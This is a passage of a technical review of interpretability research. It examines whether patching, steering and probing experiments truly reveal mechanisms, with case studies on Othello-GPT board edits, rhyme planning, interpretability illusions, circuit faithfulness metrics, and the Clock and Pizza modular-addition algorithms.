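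In normal use, nobody sets the signals against each other. When the team aligned the positional signal with whichever of the other two was stronger, the model consistently gave the answer both signals pointed to. As the team added filler between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became even less precise. The team suggests that these changes may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

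### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

An experimenter can also write a new state into a network without copying one from another run. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, made a good subject because its text and its internal state can conflict in a precise way. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules, and described the results in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The model still predicts legal moves more than 99 percent of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

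In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so the legal moves depend on colors that can change many times in a game. One explanation of Othello-GPT's success is that it tracks the board and uses its state to find legal moves. Another is that it has learned which moves tend to follow which sequences, without representing the board.

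Li and colleagues found that a probe could recover the Othello board from the model's activations. A probe alone can't show that the model uses the board to choose moves, so they changed the activations to correspond to a different board while keeping the list of moves the same. For example, an edit might turn a black disc white, which makes some moves legal and others illegal. A model that relied only on sequences of moves would not be expected to switch to the moves that are legal on the edited board. The edits did control the model's predictions in this way, although *Emergent World Representations* limits the claim to "certain situations".

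In that work, nonlinear probes recovered the board better than linear ones. A flexible probe can do some of the computation itself, so it was unclear how much of the board the model represented. Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc stays black when the turn passes but changes from "mine" to "yours", so a simple probe for black and white has trouble reading the board. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked, and the researchers could control the model by adding and subtracting vectors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

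Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy. They call this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. I agree that it is stronger evidence that the models contain this information, but the edits to Othello-GPT remain better evidence that a model uses it.

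The edits do not show that the model has a single, coherent board. In the usual account, the model first updates its board and then works out the legal moves. Overwriting a square tests only the second step. A model might estimate each of the 64 squares separately, using shortcuts that sometimes contradict one another, and still respond correctly when an experimenter changes one estimate. Nanda and colleagues also found hints that several circuits predict legal moves late in the game, so the second step may not be a single process either.

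Researchers could test coherence by reaching the same position through two orders of moves. A model that relies on one internal board should predict the same legal moves both times. Swapping the board activations between the two runs, as in causal scrubbing, should not change those predictions.

### Planning a rhyme or improvising it

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line in two ways. It might improvise, choosing ordinary words until it nears the end of the line and then looking for one that rhymes. Or it might plan, choosing the final word before starting the line and writing toward it. The finished poem may look the same either way.

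In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its 30 million units, called features, often corresponds to a single concept. The researchers formed hypotheses by tracing how features affect one another, then tested them by intervening in the original model.

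Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected to find improvisation.

To test whether these features mattered, they suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the final word only when made at the newline, several words before the final word. If the model chose its rhyme at the last moment, a change near the final word should have had more effect.

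The intervention also affected the words leading up to the end of the line. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The word "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so a signal that conveyed only the required sound could not explain this.

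The 70 percent figure measures how often the model wrote toward a word the researchers supplied, and it is weaker evidence of how often the model plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. The figure may also be slightly too high, since one example presented as a success ends in "hare" after the researchers added the "rabbit" feature, which may represent the animal more than the word.

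### Do other models plan rhymes?

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. Several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models, but their results differ, partly because they mean different things by "planning". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also changes the words leading up to that word.

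Before writing "accountant", a model has to choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen studied this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found features for the upcoming noun that helped select the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an", and boosting them made them better. Only the largest model produced "an" reliably. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect in question answering. Steering toward a different noun changed the choice of article in all 23 open models they tested.

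They also steered models toward a different rhyme. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference between activations on first lines with one ending and first lines with the other. They then added this difference to the activations at the last word of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the original one.

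This result does not distinguish planning from improvisation, because an improvising model also has to look back at the last word of the first line, and it will choose the wrong rhyme at the last moment if an experimenter has changed the sound stored there. To look for planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. The model still chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led it to the new rhyme about as well as normal lines led it to the original, so the steering had also changed earlier words in the line.

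Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favorable conclusion about Qwen3. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in about 40 percent of cases in the larger models. But the steered wording of the second line did not seem to help produce the new rhyme, because a steered model was just as likely to supply that rhyme after its original second line. They described a mechanism close to improvisation, in which features that detect the approaching end of a line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from earlier in the text.

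Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and its rhyme signal may have hidden a smaller contribution from the second line's wording. Both results would fit a model that adjusts a line's wording slightly toward its rhyme but depends mainly on looking back at the first line.

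Changing the newline is closer to the original experiment. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing and patching at the newline in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the newline than from later positions. They then replaced the newline's activation with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the new rhyme appeared in 63 percent of lines at the most effective layer (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 78 percent). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same patch had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word of the first line worked well. All three models had rhyme information at the newline, but only Gemma 3 27B made much use of it there.

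In Gemma 3 27B, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline. Patching only what those heads carried changed the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, close to the 63 percent from patching the whole activation. The experiment used five pairs of poems, and the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The patch also moved a rhyme sound to the newline, and a model could store the sound there without choosing the word until the end of the line.

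Maar and colleagues have better evidence that a newline signal can shape the rest of the line. They found strong newline steering in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, they steered the newline and looked at points midway through the second line where the model's choice of words changed. In four examples, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect on those choices. This comes closer to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, although four examples are too few to tell how often it happens.

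*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) made an early claim of replication in smaller models, but the effect it found was at a different position. Suppressing and adding rhyme features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a large effect at a single token, the last one before the rhyme word, where a change can act on the next word directly. A note added in July 2026 limited the claim accordingly. The paper's best results, probabilities of 52 and 78 percent for the chosen word, come from single cases and are not comparable with Anthropic's 70 percent across poems.

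In the follow-up *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found that even random features had their strongest effects at that last token, though these effects were much smaller. The location of the effect was therefore not evidence of planning. He then made the change at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the added word, "around", became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and it never did so without the change. The intervention affected the next word but did not redirect the rhyme.

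The scoring almost concealed this, because a line that begins with "around" may repeat the word at the end and count as a hit. Lines ending in the new rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, an apparent small success. When Jacopin excluded lines that contained the added word, the count fell from 17 to 0.

These features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire activation, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the activation from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a success rate of 1.4 percent, so any effect in this model is very small. He treats the result as a limit on where the finding applies and does not think it refutes the work on Claude.

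Model size may be part of the reason, since newline steering works in Gemma 2 9B but a newline swap fails in Gemma 2 2B. Size can't be the whole reason, though, because Llama 3.1 70B is far larger than either and still depends on the last word of the first line.

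## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

An interchange intervention counts as a success when the network's answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. This supports the algorithm only if the network reached the new answer by its normal route. An intervention can also produce that answer through a route the network never uses on ordinary inputs, and the answer alone doesn't show which route was used.

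### Two useless directions that work together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason when researchers patch a single direction in a part's activations instead of the whole part. Suppose the part has only two activations. The first tracks a feature of the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can change the output but has the same value on every input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

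Let the activations be (0, 0) in the base run and (2, 0) in the source run. Copying the first number or both numbers gives (2, 0), which has no effect because nothing uses the first number. Copying only the second replaces 0 with 0. All three null results are correct, since the network doesn't use this part to pass on the feature.

The experimenter then patches along the diagonal between the two axes. Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the amount of activation that lies along v:

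patched activation = base + (source · v − base · v) × v

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For the diagonal, v is (1/√2, 1/√2), so source · v is √2 and base · v is 0. The patched activation is √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2), or (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens on a natural input, and the output changes. The patch turned a difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant direction, which affects the output.

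Automated searches can easily find such diagonals. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way of finding directions for distributed interchange interventions, adjusts a direction until patching it produces the predicted outputs as often as possible, so a diagonal that produces those outputs scores as well as a direction the network really uses. MLP layers also have many disconnected directions that a search can combine into diagonals. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, but its output to the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the rest of the network.

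### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to" and should complete it with "Anna". In the circuit Wang's team described, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

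Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 percent means the two logits are equal on average, and a larger reduction means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

| What they patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
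|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction had a sizable effect, but most of it depended on a part of the direction that nothing later in the network uses. Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This result is the best evidence that the search was not finding something the layer had learned.

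Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. This helps explain the finding by Hase's team that ROME can change a fact in layers where causal tracing shows little sign of it. Makelov's team showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention hardly raised the probability of the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact.

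Removing the disconnected part and patching the whole component are both easy checks on an MLP, because its output weights determine exactly which directions are disconnected. The checks are harder in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later parts ignore. They instead used the directions read by three heads already known to matter, but a researcher studying a new behavior might not know which heads to use. They also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every earlier update at that token position passes through it. The result is less specific, since the residual stream carries the contributions of many parts. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, note that activation patching assumes there are no dormant parallel circuits, and that papers rarely state this assumption.

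### Are these directions really illusory?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, include several developers of DAS. They object that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone accepts, and their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had built. It takes a number x, computes three activations and outputs x again:

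activations = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third activation evidently carries the signal, but patching along the diagonal of the first two works equally well. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, this patch changes the activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third activation. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising the third activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction keeps 20 percent of its effect and looks illusory.

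This depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and the direction passes. The diagonal also passes, because this network has only one output number and removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. The test therefore cannot distinguish them. The MLP in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers, so the test can give different results for different directions there.

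Wu and colleagues have a more basic objection, which Makelov and colleagues partly accept. Rotating the axes of the toy network's activations makes the diagonal the direction that carries the signal, and the original signal direction becomes a combination of a disconnected and a dormant one. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either set of axes. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real model, the equivalent rotation would mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and other research suggests that MLPs and attention heads do different jobs. I think this is a good reason to prefer their description of GPT-2, though it relies on knowledge from outside the patching experiment.

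The two teams largely agree on the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and flipped about 70 percent of answers by patching the residual stream and 4 percent by patching the MLP. They regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything, and argue that a researcher using interchange intervention accuracy would never have been misled. They also distrust the logit measure, because it would count a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50 percent, even though no answers change. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts often contribute to one signal, and that three parts with effects this large could together change the answer.

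Requiring patches to change the model's answer would not have ruled out the results on facts, because those patches did change it. Wu and colleagues instead criticize how the directions were trained. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer and probably would not work for other facts. Testing directions on new facts is a sensible safeguard but not a sufficient one, because the MLP direction for name order kept its 46.7 percent effect on sentences with new names, objects and places.

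### Activations that never occur naturally

The patched activation (1, 1) lies outside the range that the network produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such activations with DAS, with sparse autoencoders (which rebuild activations from a small number of features), and with steering that adds the average difference between two groups of activations, as Maar's team did with rhymes. They also note that some experiments in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied feature values by up to 15.

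Swapping individual coordinates between two ordinary runs can produce an activation that never occurs naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce an unnatural activation unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes.

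Activations outside the natural range are often harmless, for instance when they differ from natural ones only in a direction that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which they are harmful. A network assigns an input to class A if the total output of three units is above zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, natural B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to one B activation raises the total to 0.5, and the network answers A. The whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, yet anyone who thought the added vector encoded the class would count the intervention as a success.

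One safeguard is to correct the patched activation by moving it to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, then check whether the effect remains. In this case it disappears, which Grant and colleagues take to confirm that the effect was unnatural. Their other B example is a reason for more caution. There, the same vector works through the first unit, which some natural A inputs also use, and the correction removes that effect too. In both cases the corrected activation is the midpoint between the two A activations, and the network does not assign that midpoint to class A either, so a mixture of natural activations may itself be unnatural.

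As a second safeguard, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the DAS search for patched activations that land far from natural activations that have the values the swap is supposed to produce. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, they trained the search on this penalty alone, and the measured distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Directions found this way also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance lowers the risk of a hidden route but does not rule one out.

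The penalty also needs natural examples with the right combination of values. These can be scarce, and for a cue-conflict experiment they may not exist. In the binding experiments, the researchers combined a position signal for one pair with a name signal for another, which no ordinary prompt does. A strict rule against unnatural activations would exclude the experiments that best distinguish rival explanations. A more useful rule is to keep each signal within its normal range and make only the combination new. The diagonal patch breaks this rule because the second coordinate is never 1 on natural inputs.

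Some researchers now report how far their interventions move activations from normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patched activations in a Gemma 3 model with the natural variation between prompts. The patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals (1 means the same direction), and their lengths were within the natural range. These results make general disruption unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a hidden route. Natural activations from different prompts were also at least 0.997 similar in most cases, so very small differences in cosine similarity can carry all the relevant information.

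The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates a check of this kind. It flags a patched activation if its distance from the average, adjusted for normal variation, is above 2, and classifies it as harmful if the patch also has a large effect. But for a bell-shaped distribution over 64 numbers, the typical adjusted distance is about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag most ordinary activations. A large effect is also expected when a researcher has found the real mechanism. Checks like this need testing on cases where the right answer is known, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes as missing from earlier work and sets out to provide.

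### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

The diagonal patch exploits a single direction, whereas causal abstraction lets researchers transform the activations in any reversible way before matching them to an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some assumptions, if the transformation is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

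These two assumptions explain most of the result. If an activation fully identifies the input, a flexible enough transformation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find such transformations. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible transformation, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100 percent for untrained models of every size, which had random weights. It was also high for the two smallest models after training, though neither had learned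 the task. In a small network for comparing pairs of inputs, the best accuracy before training was above 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The theorem is broader than the experimental results. One of the three algorithms tested on the small network stayed near 50 percent even with the flexible transformation, probably because the transformation was not powerful enough. So a moderately flexible method can't fit every algorithm, but it can fit many that the network doesn't implement.

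The usual safeguard is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, linear accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and researchers will miss real structure if it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even linear accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so the restriction is not entirely safe. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear transformations can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A somewhat more flexible transformation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

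Two other checks do not require a decision about linearity. The first is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism. This requires one more search, and both Sutter's and Makelov's teams found failures this way. The second is to test the transformation on material unlike its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. The check worked in this case, but the same team found that flexible transformations generalized to new examples when the names overlapped.

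*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between network and algorithm does not establish where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires a further assumption about which activations belong to which variable.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The method of ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other reasonable ways, and some scores were above 100 percent or below zero.

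Three choices mattered most:

- Wang's team had removed whole parts. Removing only the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- Removing activations at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions named in the circuit.

Wang's team described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. The test that best fits this description removes the other connections and leaves those positions intact. It gave a median score well above 100 percent.

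A circuit's score also depends on when the results are averaged. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the network and the circuit, a perfect score of 100 percent, even though the circuit matches the network on neither prompt. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. In GPT-2 Small, the scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

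Some of this disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose mechanisms are known, because a program called Tracr compiles them from known algorithms. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries each character's position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing the signal with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection seems essential. Replacing it with the signal from another text of the same length leaves the information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary. Both results are correct, because finding the position counts as part of the task only in the first test.

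Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on these models and concluded that none fully recovered the right one. They had defined the right circuit by zero ablation, while the methods replaced activations with those from another input, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and adapted two of the methods to score connections directly, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

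Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers decide what the circuit should explain before choosing an ablation. They should use zero ablation to study how the model decides to output a name at all, and averages to study which name it chooses. Researchers should also test connections if the claim is about connections, and report the worst cases along with the average. This takes more computing time, and the clearest evidence that it helps comes from two very small compiled models. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies similar reasoning to multiple-choice questions. It patches once from prompts with a different correct letter and once from prompts with different correct content, because the choice of comparison prompt largely determines which task the experiment measures.

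## Rival accounts of how networks add

Patching and ablation test an explanation only where the experimenter intervenes. When a network is very small and does a single arithmetic task, researchers can go further and reverse-engineer it. They work out a formula for its outputs and check it against the real outputs on every possible input.

The main test case is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 (59 × 59) possible input pairs, yet researchers have disagreed about how such networks add.

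### The Clock and the Pizza

Two of the proposed algorithms begin the same way, by placing the numbers on a circle. For a modulus n and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at this angle:

angle of a = 360° × k × a ÷ n

With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face. A higher frequency arranges them in a different order. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found circles of this kind, but finding a circle does not show how the network uses it.

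In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer and concluded that it adds the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm. The network has only the coordinates of each point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. If the inputs lie at angles A and B, trigonometric identities give the coordinates of their sum:

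cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The network then compares this point with the point for each possible answer. For an answer at angle C, the comparison gives:

Clock logit = cos(A + B − C)

This is highest when C matches the sum. The identities multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, and Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to attention.

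Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with its attention fixed, so that it could not multiply in this way. It still learned to add perfectly. They concluded that it used a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the center that is the same for every pair with the same sum. To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. An MLP can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is:

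Pizza logit = |cos((A − B) ÷ 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, makes the signal's strength depend on the difference between the inputs. That difference has no effect in the Clock. The following pairs all add up to 6 modulo 12, and the frequency is 1.

| Inputs | Angles | Clock logit for 6 | Pizza logit for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90° and 90° | 1 | 1 |
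| 2 and 4 | 60° and 120° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 30° and 150° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 0° and 180° | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The Clock adds 0 and 180 degrees to get 180 degrees, the position of 6. The Pizza averages the points and gets (0, 0), the center of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the center, although their sum is 8, so the Pizza cannot determine either pair's sum from the midpoint.

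With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but the signal is still weak for pairs that are nearly opposite. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

### Measures that separated them

Both algorithms can give the right answer every time, so Zhong and colleagues looked at the logits behind the answers. They compared the network with fixed attention to an ordinary one, using two measures:

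- Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on the difference, as the Pizza predicts. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.
- Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs' representations affect a logit in the same way. They should in the Pizza, which uses only the average of the two points. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37 percent and the ordinary one 33.36 percent.

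They also removed all but one circle from each network's input representations. The two algorithms should then make different mistakes, which the other circles normally prevent. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero at particular differences between the inputs. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the remaining logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. If they had tested only the Clock formula, 75 percent might have looked like good support for it.

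With a single circle, the ordinary network's logits varied with the sum of the inputs, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network's final comparison step is imperfect.

They then trained networks with attention ranging from fixed to fully learned. The Pizza dominated when attention was closer to fixed and the Clock when it was closer to fully learned, with a fairly sharp change between them, though some networks may have combined the two. The two algorithms together don't cover every network, because only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they trained placed the numbers on circles.

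### Are they one algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to an evenly spaced set of numbers, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

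In McCracken and colleagues' account, networks use a similar but less exact method. The neurons for each frequency pick out numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the answer is where the selections overlap. This also works for a prime modulus such as 59. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed that pattern. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that pick out exactly spaced sets.

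This account is compatible with the findings of Zhong's team. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the selections in very different ways, much as two programs can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. Their general algorithm predicts how many frequencies a network will need, while the more detailed descriptions of the circuits predict which input pairs the network will get wrong if only one frequency is left.

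Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not occur naturally at all. They start from the finding that each first-layer neuron in these networks receives approximately the sum of two waves, one for each number:

input to a neuron = cos(A + first shift) + cos(B + second shift)

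*Assign and Add* (2026) found a near-perfect match to this form in a model that combines modular addition with another task. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons keep both points separate, and the possible activations form a doughnut-shaped surface. Neither case gives the Clock's single point on a circle.

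Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a Clock and a Pizza network released by Zhong's team and found the filled disc expected of a Pizza in both. They also trained 703 networks with fixed attention and 703 with learned attention. In both groups, the neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which suggests that each neuron shifts the two numbers by nearly equal amounts.

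Their other results are less uniform. Networks with fixed and learned attention differed by only 0.03 in where their neurons responded most strongly, on a statistical distance where 0 means identical, but by 0.21 in distance irrelevance and 0.78 in gradient symmetricity. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the two designs are "very close to each other under all metrics". The team also reports that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks respond partly to the sum of the angles, which requires multiplication. Its estimates of the shifts assume the two-wave form, so they can't show how often neurons depart from it. The networks that Zhong's team called Clocks probably do much of their computation the way the Pizza does, with some multiplication by attention.

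Similar intervention results would not settle whether two circuits are the same. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), models learned modular arithmetic in two artificial languages. In each language, a few wave components were sufficient and necessary for good performance. The paper notes that the models might still use different frequencies or different complete circuits for the two languages.

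### Representations, cosets and reorderings

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set whose members combine in pairs to give another member, subject to a few rules. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group. Applying two reorderings in a row has the same result as applying one of the 120, and researchers train networks to predict which one.

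Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks use representations, which here means matrices that stand for the reorderings. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. The network would convert its inputs to matrices, multiply them and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Adding angles on a circle is a simple case of this, so the account generalizes the Clock.

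Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network but concluded that the networks work by elimination. In their account, each neuron is associated with a set of reorderings based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide the group. A typical set contains every reordering that moves the first object to second place. If the right answer lies outside the set, the neuron activates and raises the logits of the reorderings outside it. Otherwise, it barely activates. Together, many neurons can single out one answer.

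In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that every network they examined had the properties that both teams had described. Neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team had not explained how the network multiplies the matrices, and the coset account left many of the weights unspecified.

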